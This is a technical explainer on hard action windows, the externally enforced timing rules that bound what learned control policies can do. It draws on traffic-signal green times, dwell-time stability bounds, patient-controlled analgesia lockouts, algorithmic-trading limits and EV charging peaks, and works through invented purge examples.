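# Hard time windows as a fallback against risky actions in learned control policies

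## What is a hard action window?

A hard action window is the set of times when a controller is allowed to execute a certain action. At any other time, separate code blocks the action even if the software that chooses actions requests it, and that software cannot change the code. Traffic engineers have used such rules for decades. Once a light turns green, it must stay green for a minimum number of seconds, and it cannot stay green beyond a maximum while cross traffic is waiting. Researchers now use data or trial and error to train software that runs traffic lights and other equipment. The trained software follows a learned control policy, which is a rule that picks an action from what the controller observes and that no engineer wrote line by line. A hard action window limits what such a policy can do, even if nobody understands how it picks actions.

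### Learned policies and rare mistakes

The standard model of a control problem is the Markov decision process. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that the controller receives after each action, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. At a traffic light, the state could hold the queue in each lane and the current signal, the action could be which traffic gets green next, and the reward could be the negative of the total delay.

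A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial: a program (the "agent") acts, receives rewards and adjusts. The target, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, is cumulative reward over the long run, so a good policy may accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards:

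$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k)\right], \quad s_0 = s.$$

This is an average, and a high average can hide a rare and very large loss. In a constructed example, one policy earns 1 point per decision, except that once in 100,000 decisions it takes an action that loses 10,000 points. Its average is about 0.9. A more cautious policy earns 0.85 points on every decision. Training that maximises the average will favour the first policy. At one decision every four seconds, the large loss occurs every four to five days on average, but a test of 10,000 decisions would miss it about nine times in ten.

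The testing problem is general. According to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), highly reliable agents fail so rarely that ordinary random sampling cannot give the necessary guarantees. A heavy penalty does not necessarily remove the mistakes either. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action of an agent that was learning a video game. The blocking then stopped, and the agent instead received a large negative reward for each catastrophe. It learned to avoid most of them, but the rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero. The likely cause was forgetting, in which further training overwrites what a network learned from events that have become rare. Even after a standard agent had mastered the game Pong, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The catastrophe rate fell only when the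 researchers set the learning rate to zero, so part of this problem is specific to policies that keep learning while in use. Freezing the policy is only a partial remedy, because trained agents also struggle in states unlike those in their training, which Krasowski and colleagues list among the reasons a correct reward does not guarantee a safe policy.

### The definition and its four forms

In the simplest Markov decision process every action is available in every state and at every time. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a reference work on planning under uncertainty, gives the more general version, in which each state has its own feasible set of actions at each stage. Xu, Yin and Liu (2019), in *Reachable Space Characterization of Markov Decision Processes with Time Variability*, write this set as $A(s,t)$. Their problem is steering a marine vehicle through changing ocean currents,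 and they require that the policy choose from the set, $\pi(s,t) \in A(s,t)$. The best achievable value then satisfies

$$v(s,t) = \max_{a \in A(s,t)} \Big\{ R(s,t,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[v(s',t') \mid s,a;t\big] \Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $t'$ the time of arrival there. Time enters this equation in three places: the reward, the transitions and the set under the maximum. A window needs only the last of these.

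A hard action window is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes $A(s,t)$ depend on the clock. The usual feasible set in planning contains the actions that are possible. A window also removes possible actions that the designer does not want at that time. It is hard because code outside the policy enforces it, so an action that is not in $A(s,t)$ does not happen even if the policy requests it.

Hard action windows take four forms. An opening time forbids an action before a given moment. For example, a program that decides when to abandon a sales call might be unable to hang up during the first minute. A closing time forbids the action after a given moment, as when a race-strategy program can no longer order a pit stop in the last three laps. A deadline requires the action by a fixed time. If the policy has not taken it by then, the system takes it automatically, which is called a forced action.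 A minimum dwell time applies to repeated switching and sets how long the controller must wait between switches. In the table, $b$ stands for the action that the rule restricts.

| Form | Permitted set | Clock starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Opening time | $b \notin A(s,t)$ while $t < t_{open}$ | start of the task |
| Closing time | $b \notin A(s,t)$ once $t > t_{close}$ | start of the task |
| Deadline | $A(s,t) = \{b\}$ from $t = D$, if $b$ has not yet happened | start of the task, or a triggering event |
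| Minimum dwell time | only the current setting, while less than $d$ has passed | the last switch |

The dwell time slightly complicates the theory because the policy restarts the clock each time it switches, so the permitted actions depend on past actions. Adding the time since the last switch to the state solves this. Xu and colleagues do the same with ordinary clock time. They treat each pair of a state and a time as a single state, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again but with many more states.

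### Minimum and maximum green

A traffic signal combines a dwell time with a deadline. Engineers divide its operation into phases, each giving a green light to traffic movements that do not conflict. The minimum green is the shortest time a phase must stay green. Drivers need time to react and start moving, and the risk of rear-end crashes rises if the light changes sooner than they expect. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) gives typical minimums of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 miles per hour, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn.

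Detector placement can require a longer minimum green. If there is no detector at the stop line, the controller cannot detect a car waiting between the line and the nearest upstream detector, so the green has to be long enough to clear that stretch of road. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* uses the formula $3 + 2n$ seconds for $n$ queued vehicles, at 25 feet per vehicle. A detector 150 feet from the stop line leaves room for six vehicles, which gives 15 seconds.

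The minimum green rule is easy to write as a permitted set. Usaid, Silaych and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control*, do so for a learned controller that they have designed but not yet trained. Let $\Phi$ be the set of all green phases at one intersection, $q_t$ the phase that is green now, and $\tau_t$ the time since it turned green. Then

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \{q_t\} & \text{if } \tau_t < g_{min}, \\ \Phi & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

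Until $g_{min}$ has passed, the controller can only keep the current phase. After that, it can keep the phase or change to any other. The rule does not use traffic counts, queue lengths or estimates of danger.

The maximum green is a deadline for ending the phase. In ordinary signal controllers, its timer starts when a vehicle or pedestrian on a conflicting phase places a "call" (a request for service). If nobody else is waiting, the light can stay green indefinitely. Once the timer is running, a long enough gap in the traffic can still end the phase early. If no such gap occurs, the controller ends the phase when the timer expires, which engineers call "maxing out". With $m_t$ for the time on this timer, a third line extends the rule above: when $m_t \geq g_{max}$, the permitted set is $\Phi \setminus \{q_t\}$, every phase except the current one. Forcing a change therefore also requires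 a rule for choosing the next phase. Conventional controllers go to the next phase in the sequence that has demand.

Typical maximums range from 50–70 seconds on fast major roads down to 15–30 seconds for left turns. They limit how long other traffic waits and also guard against broken equipment. A vehicle detector normally fails by placing a continuous call, as if cars never stopped arriving, and without a maximum the controller could hold that green for as long as the fault lasted. FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, a guide for agencies with small budgets, advises engineers to treat the maximum, for most phases, as a safety limit that ends a green which unbroken traffic would otherwise prolong. Even with a maximum, a phase with a failed detector runs to its limit in every cycle, wasting some green time until someone repairs the detector.

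Two windows can also conflict. A 7-second walk signal plus the time to cross 80 feet at normal walking speed is about 30 seconds, while the maximum green on a local street may be only 20. No action would then satisfy both rules, so the designer has to decide beforehand which one takes priority. Signal controllers extend the green past its maximum until the pedestrian interval has finished.

### One decision, step by step

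*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (Adam and Schmidtner, 2026) describes the whole cycle for a learned policy that gives buses priority at simulated intersections. The minimum green is 20 seconds, longer than the manual's usual values, and the maximum is 50 seconds. The following happens every four seconds.

1. The policy receives an observation. It includes the current phase, the traffic within 250 metres, the positions of approaching buses, and the time since the last phase change.
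2. The policy requests a phase, which may be the current one.
3. A layer of code between the policy and the signal checks the request against the timing rules.
4. If the request passes, the signal shows yellow for three seconds and then turns green for the new phase.
5. If the layer blocks the request, the default action runs, and here that means keeping the current green.

If the four-second rhythm continues through the yellow, decisions fall at 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 seconds into the new green. The layer blocks a request for a different phase at 17 seconds but allows it at 21. The 50-second upper limit falls between the decisions at 49 and 53 seconds. A deadline that has to hold to the second therefore needs its own timer, because the next request comes too late. The timer also works if the policy has crashed and sends no requests.

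Choosing the default action requires as much care as choosing the window. Holding a green light for another four seconds is mostly harmless, but doing nothing also has consequences, and in other tasks it may be dangerous. For example, a vehicle may keep its speed because the code has blocked a braking request.

### What becomes of a blocked request

In Adam and Schmidtner's system, the layer drops a blocked request and carries nothing over. Four seconds later, the policy makes a new request from a new observation. If the traffic has changed, the new request may differ from the blocked one.

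The alternative is to queue the request, and traffic signal controllers have long offered both options for calls from vehicle detectors. With what the National Academies manual calls non-locking memory, a call lasts only while the vehicle is on the detector, so the call ends if the driver turns right on red. With locking memory, the controller keeps the call until it has served the phase, even if the vehicle has left. Queueing prevents a request from being lost, but the reason for the request may be gone by the time the controller acts on it.

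The code can also replace the requested action with another one. Krasowski and colleagues describe several ways to do this in systems that check actions for safety: draw a permitted action at random, hand over to a fixed failsafe controller, or search for the permitted action closest to the one requested. The simplest failsafe controller holds the current setting.

An action can still happen after its request is dropped. A policy that requests a phase change at 17 seconds may well request it again at 21, when the change is possible. The window has then moved the action to a later time, making it a displaced action, and this reduces the damage only if the action is less harmful later.

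### Masks, shields and constrained training

One common way to implement a window is an action mask, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the controller first works out which of eight phase combinations the timing rules allow. The policy network scores every combination, and the mask replaces the scores of the forbidden ones with large negative numbers, so their probabilities are practically zero when the scores are converted. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same method to make the policy keep the current phase during the minimum green, the yellow and the clearance time that follows. They also save computation by lengthening the interval between decisions while there is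 nothing to decide at an intersection.

A window can be built into the set of actions a policy can choose from. The policy in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) follows a fixed phase order and chooses only how long the current green will last, from 15 to 60 seconds. It cannot request a duration outside that window.

A mask limits what the policy can choose but does not control the equipment, so it makes a window hard only if the policy cannot bypass it. Usaid and colleagues therefore apply a mask before the choice and separately enforce the physical change of lights. Adam and Schmidtner train one kind of learner with a mask and another without. The learner without a mask loses 120 points of reward for each request the rules forbid. This penalty discourages such requests but cannot prevent them, so the layer of code blocks any that still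 occur.

A hard action window restricts what the controller can execute based only on the time, without changing the training objective. Two other methods address the same kind of mistake. A shield checks each proposed action against the current state and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Constrained reinforcement learning changes the training objective so that the policy maximises reward while keeping a measured cost, usually its average, under a limit.

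## When does a window limit the losses from bad actions?

Even if training has failed, a hard action window restricts the policy to the permitted sets $A(s,t)$, so it can do no worse than the worst policy that picks from the same sets. Whether this helps depends on how much damage that worst policy can do.

### The worst policy that obeys the window

Let $F(s,t)$ be the lowest value that any policy obeying the window can have from state $s$ at time $t$. This floor satisfies the equation for the best achievable value, with a minimum in place of the maximum:

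$$F(s,t) = \min_{a \in A(s,t)} \Big\{ R(s,t,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(s',t') \mid s,a;t\big] \Big\}.$$

In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) prove the properties that a window needs for problems with finitely many states and actions. The equation has exactly one solution, and a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state reaches the minimum from every starting point. Policies that choose at random or use the whole past cannot go lower. The proof reverses the sign of every reward, so finding the worst policy becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. A designer with a model of the plant can therefore compute the minimum by standard methods, without knowing anything about the learned policy. Clock time can be included in the state. The idea goes back at least to *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*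 (2015), where a set of permitted actions is sound only if every strategy that picks from it is sound.

Removing an action from a permitted set cannot lower the worst result that any policy could get, as long as at least one action remains, because the minimum over fewer options cannot be smaller. But a particular policy may do worse with a window than without one, because blocking a request changes what happens afterwards.

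The floor averages over chance events in the environment but not over the policy's mistakes. The worst policy takes a disastrous action whenever the window permits it, so $F$ includes the loss in full. The loss from a rare event outside the policy, such as a jammed valve, can still have little effect on the average. To bound the worst single run, the designer replaces the expectation with the lowest value over all next states that can occur.

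Whether a floor holds also depends on the model used to set it. Song and Marrero tested this on treatments for high blood pressure, looking for sets of treatments from which doctor and patient could choose freely each year while losing at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years compared with the best possible treatment plan. The limit had to hold for every plausible forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol. They found such sets, with a real choice in them, for 93.6% of about 32 million adults. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, their method met the limit for only 0.2%. A time window could fail in the same way if its designer relies on a single forecast of the dangerous hours.

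### Counting the actions that fit

Designers often lack a full model but know roughly how much loss one bad action can cause. Suppose that only one action, $b$, is risky, and that it can be taken at most $k$ times in the window. Let $L$ be the largest loss, including all later consequences, from taking $b$ once, compared with taking the default action at that moment and never taking $b$ afterwards.

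Now take any run and replace the last $b$ with the default action. No further $b$ follows it, so by definition the replacement gains at most $L$. The action before it is now the last one, and replacing it also gains at most $L$. After at most $k$ replacements no $b$ remains, so

$$V^{\text{default}} - V^{\pi} \le kL.$$

If outcomes are random, $L$ is an expected loss and the bound applies to expected losses. If earlier actions can make later ones more harmful, $L$ must be the loss in the worst state the earlier actions can produce.

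A window alone may leave $k$ very large. A controller that decides every four seconds makes about 900 decisions in an hour, and a bound of $900L$ is rarely useful. Requiring a minimum dwell time $d$ between actions helps, because a window of length $w$ then holds at most $\lfloor w/d \rfloor + 1$ of them. Hospital pumps for patient-controlled pain relief work this way. After the patient presses a button for a dose, the pump ignores the button for a "lockout" interval. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* gives six minutes as the common setting. At that setting, at most eleven doses fit into sixty minutes, counting one at each end. According to the review *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, many pumps also have a maximum hourly dose, which bounds the total directly.

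Financial regulators limit both $k$ and $L$ for algorithmic trading, in which software decides the timing, price or size of orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms to cap the value and volume of each order. It also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can execute automatically, after which the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Because traders could easily get round a cap on order size alone by splitting a large order into small ones, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, rules out slicing a blocked order to get it through. It also does not count a block as hard if a trader can override it.

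Probabilities of disaster add up in the same way as losses. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example in which the chance of reaching a bad state must stay at or below 10%. A common type of shield checks each action by how much it raises the risk at that step. It permits two actions that are each acceptable alone, but a policy that takes both exceeds the limit. If the number of actions $k$ is known and each adds at most $p$ to the probability of disaster, together they add at most $kp$.

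A cap on $k$ can also increase the loss from each action. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) trained policies under a hard budget of interventions, some with a brief effect and some with a lasting one. The lasting kind made up about 20% of the policy's interventions with a budget of 200, and about 41% with a budget of 100 or 50. No method in the study's main comparison exceeded its budget, but a designer who estimates $L$ from a policy with a large budget may underestimate it for one with a small budget.

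### Three conditions

The bounds hold for any window, but they are useful only under three conditions. The action must be much more harmful outside the window than inside it. Otherwise the window blocks good and bad actions alike. The default action must be safe, because the system falls back on it whenever the code blocks a request. The harm of an action inside the window must have a known limit, because the window does not prevent bad actions at permitted times.

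### A constructed example: one purge per shift

In this invented example, a plant needs one purge in each ten-hour shift. On ordinary days, which are 90% of all days, a purge in hours 4 to 6 earns 10 points and a purge at any other hour loses 40. The remaining 10% are early days, when residue builds up sooner. On these, a purge at hour 2 earns 30, a purge in hours 4 to 6 earns 10, and a purge at any other hour loses 40. A shift without a purge earns 0.

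A learned policy uses the plant's sensor readings to choose when to purge. It classifies every early day correctly, but it also misclassifies a share $e$ of ordinary days as early. It requests the purge at hour 2 on every day it classifies as early. On the other days, it purges in hours 4 to 6.

Without a window, the policy loses 40 points on every ordinary day that it mistakes for an early one. If $e$ is one in a thousand, this happens about once in 1,100 days, so it probably wouldn't occur during a trial of several months. The worst day is −40 for any nonzero $e$.

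Now suppose code outside the policy permits the purge only in hours 4 to 6. When the policy requests a purge at hour 2, the code blocks the request and the plant keeps running. If the policy requests it again during the window, the purge earns 10. If it does not, for example because it treats the purge as already done, the shift ends without one and earns 0, which is the least any policy can earn under this restriction.

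A deadline removes this last case. If the plant has not purged by hour 6, the system purges automatically, which earns 10 on both kinds of day. Every policy then earns 10 every day.

| Rule | Worst day, any policy | Best day, any policy |
|---|---|---|
| No window | −40 | 30 |
| Purge only in hours 4 to 6 | 0 | 10 |
| The same, with a forced purge at hour 6 | 10 | 10 |

None of the values in the table depends on $e$, so the designer can use them without knowing how often the policy is wrong. But the window also rules out the 30 points available on early days, and whether it improves the average result depends on $e$.

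The example meets all three conditions. Hours 4 to 6 are good on both kinds of day, waiting has no penalty before hour 6, and a purge inside the window cannot lose points. The rest of this section first covers systems that can switch any number of times, then changes these assumptions one at a time.

### Dwell times and stability

In a system that runs for months, the number of switches has no limit, so $kL$ has none either. For this case, control theory instead guarantees that a long enough minimum dwell time keeps the system's state within a fixed range forever.

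Fast switching can be dangerous even between controllers that are each safe alone. A stable controller eventually brings the system back towards its target, but may first push it further away. If the system switches at that moment, the next controller starts from a worse position and may push it further still. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, simulate a system with four stable controllers. If two of them alternate at every step, the state can grow by about 18% every two steps, or more than 4,000-fold in 100 steps.

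Their theorem concerns a learner that picks one of $N$ candidate controllers at each step. The vector $x_t$ describes how far the system is from its target at step $t$, and $\lVert x_t \rVert$ is its length. Every candidate, when it runs alone, must satisfy

$$\lVert x_t \rVert \le \kappa \rho^{t} \lVert x_0 \rVert + \beta W.$$

Here $\kappa \ge 1$ is the overshoot, the factor by which the state may grow before it shrinks. The decay factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the effect of the starting state fades at each step. $W$ is the largest disturbance that can hit the system in one step, for example a gust of wind, and $\beta$ converts $W$ into the size of the deviation that repeated disturbances can sustain.

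Between the learner and the system sits a filter. After each switch it keeps the same controller for at least $\tau$ steps, whatever the learner requests. It does not queue blocked requests, and when the $\tau$ steps are over it follows the learner's current choice. If

$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log (1/\rho)},$$

then the state satisfies, at every step,

$$\lVert x_t \rVert \le \kappa \lVert x_0 \rVert + \left( \frac{\kappa}{1 - \kappa\rho^{\tau}} + 1 \right) \beta W.$$

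The proof follows the state from one switch to the next. Switches are at least $\tau$ steps apart, so if the state has norm $\lVert x \rVert$ at one switch, its norm at the next is at most $\kappa\rho^{\tau}\lVert x \rVert + \beta W$. The condition on $\tau$ is equivalent to $\kappa\rho^{\tau} < 1$, which means that the time between switches is long enough for the decay to outweigh the overshoot. The contribution of the initial state then shrinks with each switch, and the disturbance terms form a geometric series that sums to at most $\beta W/(1-\kappa\rho^{\tau})$. Between switches, the state can still grow by a factor of $\kappa$ and the disturbance can add another $\beta W$, which gives the bound.

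For $\kappa = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the threshold is 6.6 steps. A dwell time of 7 steps satisfies the theorem, but the disturbance term is then about $47\beta W$. It falls to about $15\beta W$ at 8 steps and $4.7\beta W$ at 14, and no dwell time brings it below $3\beta W$. A designer should therefore choose a dwell time well above the threshold, because just above it the state is bounded but the bound may be too large to help.

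The proof holds however the learner chooses, even if the learner is badly trained or requests the most harmful switches it can find. The proof assumes that all candidates are stable and that the designer knows $\kappa$, $\rho$, $\beta$ and $W$.

### What the dwell time costs the learner

Nakamura and colleagues also prove that a good learner can still perform well behind the filter. They measure this by regret, $R_T$, which is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps minus the cost of the single controller that would have been best over the whole run. Their learner gives each controller a probability that falls as its past costs rise. It draws its choices in a way that changes controller as rarely as these probabilities allow. The bound is

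$$R_T \le \eta\,T\left[\frac{(2\tau+1)\,\Delta_c^2}{8} + \frac{\alpha\,\Delta_c}{4}\right] + \frac{\log N}{\eta}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner reacts to past costs. $\Delta_c$ bounds the difference in cost between any two controllers in one step, and $\alpha$ bounds the extra cost of each switch while the system settles. With $\eta$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log N / T}$, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \log N}$, so the average excess cost per step shrinks towards zero. This is the same rate as in the standard problem of learning which of $N$ experts to follow, which has no dwell time.

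A longer dwell time has two opposing effects on the expression in square brackets. The term with $\tau$ grows because the learner may have to stay with a poor controller for longer. But $\alpha$ depends on how large the state can get, so it falls steeply as $\tau$ moves away from the threshold. The shortest permitted dwell time therefore does not necessarily give the best bound.

The regret bound needs stronger assumptions than the stability bound. After each step, the learner must see the full cost function and be able to work out the cost every other controller would have incurred. The disturbances and cost functions also must not depend on the learner's choices.

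In the simulations, $\kappa$ was 5.2, $\rho$ was 0.78 and the dwell time was 7 steps, just above the threshold of 6.6. Over 500 trials with randomly changing costs, regret was similar with and without the filter. The researchers then constructed a sequence of costs that encouraged the learner to alternate between the two incompatible controllers. In 300 trials of 500 steps, the filter kept regret and the state small, while both were much larger without it. A dwell time may therefore look unnecessary in ordinary testing. The theorem is cautious compared with these results, since for these values it guarantees only that the state stays below about 290, with disturbances no larger than 0.2.

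If nobody knows how the system behaves, the designer cannot calculate $\kappa$ and $\rho$ in advance. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) estimates the dwell times from data while the system runs. It covers a narrower setting, in which the system is linear and the order of the operating modes is set externally, so the algorithm decides only when to switch and how to control each mode. The paper bounds the error of the estimated dwell times, but the protection is now statistical and depends on what the algorithm has learned so far.

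Delays and continued learning both require longer dwell times. In the model of *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), the required average dwell time is a constant divided by the rate at which the system settles, and both effects reduce that rate. Without either, the required average in the simulated system is 1.3 seconds. If learning cancelled half of the settling rate, the required average would double to 2.6 seconds, and if it cancelled all of it, no dwell time would be long enough. A dwell time that was safe for a frozen policy may be too short for one that keeps learning.

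### Harmful waiting

Suppose that a shift without a purge loses 100 points instead of earning 0. The learned policy always purges, so without a window its worst result is still −40. With the window, the code may drop a purge request at hour 2 that the policy never repeats, which lowers the policy's worst result to −100. Some policies never purge, so the worst result over all policies was already −100 and the general guarantee still holds.

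A forced purge at hour 6 solves the problem in the example. In other tasks the harm of waiting depends on the state, so a fixed deadline may be too late on some days and needlessly early on others. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy chooses both a control input and how long to wait before its next decision. A hard safety check on the waiting time then limits how long the policy can stay passive.

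The default action can be something other than the current setting. *Switched Optimal Control with Dwell Time Constraints* (Sakha and Kamalapurkar, 2025) removes switches that come too soon from a planned schedule. For each gap, the method estimates how the total cost would change under each available mode and keeps the mode with the lowest estimate. This requires a model of the system.

Another option is to let a person release blocked actions. The European Commission's trading rules permit this temporarily for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk managers have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. This is too slow for a blocked braking request, so in a vehicle it is better to restrict only the action that adds risk, such as accelerating, and always allow braking.

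### Dangerous forced actions

A deadline removes the policy's option of doing nothing. Suppose a vent is blocked one day in a thousand, and a purge at any hour of that day loses 500. A policy that detects the blocked vent would skip the purge and earn 0, but the system purges at hour 6 anyway. The forced purge lowers the worst day's result from 10 to −500, even when the policy has made no mistake. Forced phase changes at traffic signals carry a similar risk, since the timer can expire at a bad moment.

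The designer can choose a forced action that is safe in every state, even if it earns less. Under the trading rules, for example, the system shuts down at the limit and waits for a person. The equivalent in the plant would be to stop production and call an operator at hour 6. The code could also check the vent before it forces the purge. The guarantee would then depend on the vent sensor as well as the clock, but one sensor is easier to test than a learned policy.

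### Bunching when the window opens

An action blocked by a window often happens later instead. If many controllers share a window, their delayed actions may all happen the moment it opens. Electric cars provide the best evidence. Many tariffs make electricity cheap at night to shift charging away from the evening peak. These tariffs are not hard windows, since drivers can still charge at any time, but they concentrate charging in similar ways.

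*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of cars whose charging responds to prices. Almost all found a new peak, either in the cheapest hour or at the start of the cheap period. One field study in the review, a randomised experiment with 202 car owners in Alberta, tested a reward for off-peak charging. With the reward, overloads in those hours rose by 133%, and total overloads more than doubled. At a Danish substation and several industrial sites, 76% of overloads fell in the night hours, when other demand is low. The designers of such tariffs had chosen those hours because demand was low, and the tariffs helped to raise it.

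One remedy is a random delay. The UK's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require charge points to wait for a random time of up to 10 minutes, and to be capable of waiting up to 30. This makes demand rise more gradually but hardly lowers the peak. In Hirth's simulated households, the average car needs about 5 kilowatt-hours a day from its home charger, or 27 minutes at full power. If every car starts within 10 minutes of the window opening, all of them are charging between minute 10 and minute 27. Even with delays of up to 30 minutes, about 90% of the cars would be charging at once. Staggered windows, which open at different times for different groups, can spread the load further if the gaps between openings are longer than the action itself.

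Hirth argues that most studies exaggerate the problem because they treat prices as fixed. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, that hour becomes more expensive and some of them move to other hours. In the simulation, half of all households had a car that responded to prices. The local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices, but only by 5% when prices reacted, after adjustment for the growth in consumption. Peaks remained where one neighbourhood had far more such cars than the national average. A hard window has no price that rises as it fills up, so it would lack this correction unless the designer added a similar mechanism.

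Bunching can also occur with a single controller. If the limit is ten actions per clock hour, a policy can take ten just before the hour ends and ten more just after. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) studies limits that must hold in every window of a given length, including overlapping ones, which prevents this bunching. The permitted actions then depend on recent actions as well as the clock. For a simple count, the code needs to store only the times of the last ten actions. Dropping blocked requests instead of queueing them also helps by preventing a backlog.

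### Actions that outlast the window

A window controls when an action starts, but the action's effects may continue after the window closes. Suppose a purge takes 90 minutes and becomes dangerous after hour 6. If the window closes at hour 6, a purge that starts at hour 5.9 is allowed and still causes the loss. The window has to close 90 minutes earlier, at hour 4.5, and a forced purge also has to start by then.

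The pain pumps show how hard it can be to allow for this. The usual six-minute lockout is based on the roughly five minutes that most opioids take to begin working. Their effect peaks after 7 to 15 minutes, so a patient can receive a second dose before the first has reached full strength. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* suggests that ten minutes would in theory be safer, although that is still shorter than the slowest peak. It also notes that in earlier studies the length of the lockout had little or no effect on pain relief or side effects, so a longer lockout may not bring a measurable benefit.

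When the duration of an effect varies, the code can measure the effect instead of assuming it. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* describes a pump that monitors oxygen saturation and pulse. If either crosses a safety threshold, the pump pauses, then restarts with a longer lockout. While the readings are normal, it can shorten or lengthen the lockout to match the patient's need for pain relief, because too long a one would leave the patient in pain. The pump combines a time window with a simple shield, and it needs working sensors.

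### When the dangerous hours shift

The designer fixes a window in advance, and conditions may change afterwards. Suppose the plant switches to a new raw material, and the good hours for purging on ordinary days move from 4–6 to 7–9. On those days, the window now permits a purge only at hours when purging loses 40. Without a deadline, a policy that notices the change can refuse to purge and earn 0. The forced purge at hour 6, which gave the strongest guarantee before the change, now loses 40 every ordinary day, whatever the policy has learned.

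The constraints can also adapt to changing conditions. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), the system estimates the current conditions and updates three safety constraints, all of which an action must satisfy. If the proposed action fails, a fallback rule selects one that passes. The updated constraints can respond to a change that a fixed window would miss. However, the set of permitted actions depends on an estimate that can be wrong, so the safety guarantee depends on what the system has learned.

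A more cautious approach is to keep the window fixed between reviews and have people move it. ESMA expects firms to involve their risk management and compliance staff in any change to a hard block, and traders may not change one on their own. At a plant, engineers could compare the window with recent records regularly and after every change of equipment or material. Between reviews, the code could count blocked actions and raise an alarm if the number jumps, since a sudden run of blocked purges at hour 8 may be the policy's response to a real change.

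## How much performance does a window give up?

A window blocks some good actions, such as a purge at hour 2 on an early day. Whether it is worth using depends on how much performance a perfect policy would lose under it and how many mistakes the real policy makes.

### The window cost

Let $V^*$ be the best value that any policy can achieve without the window, and $V^*_W$ the best value that any policy can achieve while obeying the window $W$. The window cost is the difference:

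$$C(W) = V^* - V^*_W.$$

If the policy can read the clock, the optimal value $V^*$ is at least as high without a window as with one, because every policy that obeys the window is also available without it. This also holds for deadlines, because an unrestricted policy can choose to purge at hour 6 without a timer to force it. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli et al., 2020) makes the same point about a related restriction, in which the policy chooses an action only at every $k$-th step and repeats it in between. The best policy that cannot read the clock may do better with a window, because the window may supply timing information that the policy lacks.

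The window cost depends on the task and the window, and is the same for every learning algorithm. A learned policy $\pi$ also makes mistakes at permitted times. If $V^{\pi}_W$ is its value with the window in force, its total shortfall has two parts:

$$V^* - V^{\pi}_W = \underbrace{(V^* - V^*_W)}_{\text{window cost}} + \underbrace{(V^*_W - V^{\pi}_W)}_{\text{remaining error}}.$$

Metelli and colleagues also split the shortfall of their restricted policies this way. Nakamura and colleagues' regret bound covers only the remaining error, because the single controller in their comparison never switches and so meets any dwell-time requirement.

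Without the window, the shortfall is simply the policy's error, $V^* - V^{\pi}$. The window therefore raises the average result when

$$V^* - V^*_W \;<\; (V^* - V^{\pi}) - (V^*_W - V^{\pi}_W),$$

that is, when the window removes more error than it costs. This is only algebra, but it identifies the quantities that a designer has to estimate.

### The break-even error rate

In the purge example, a perfect policy earns 10 points on ordinary days and 30 on early days, an average of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 30 = 12$. With the window and its forced purge, every policy earns 10 every day. The window therefore gives up an average of 2 points per shift, and there is no remaining error.

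The learned policy treats a share $e$ of ordinary days as early and loses 40 on each of them instead of earning 10. Without the window, its average is

$$0.9\,\big[10(1-e) - 40e\big] + 0.1 \times 30 = 12 - 45e.$$

The window wins once $45e$ exceeds 2, which happens at $e = 2/45$, or about 4.4%.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let $q$ be the share of days on which acting outside the window is right, $G$ the gain from doing so on those days, and $D$ the damage from doing so on any other day, both compared with acting inside the window. The window cost is $qG$, the policy's false alarms cost $(1-q)De$, and the break-even rate is

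$$e^* = \frac{qG}{(1-q)D}.$$

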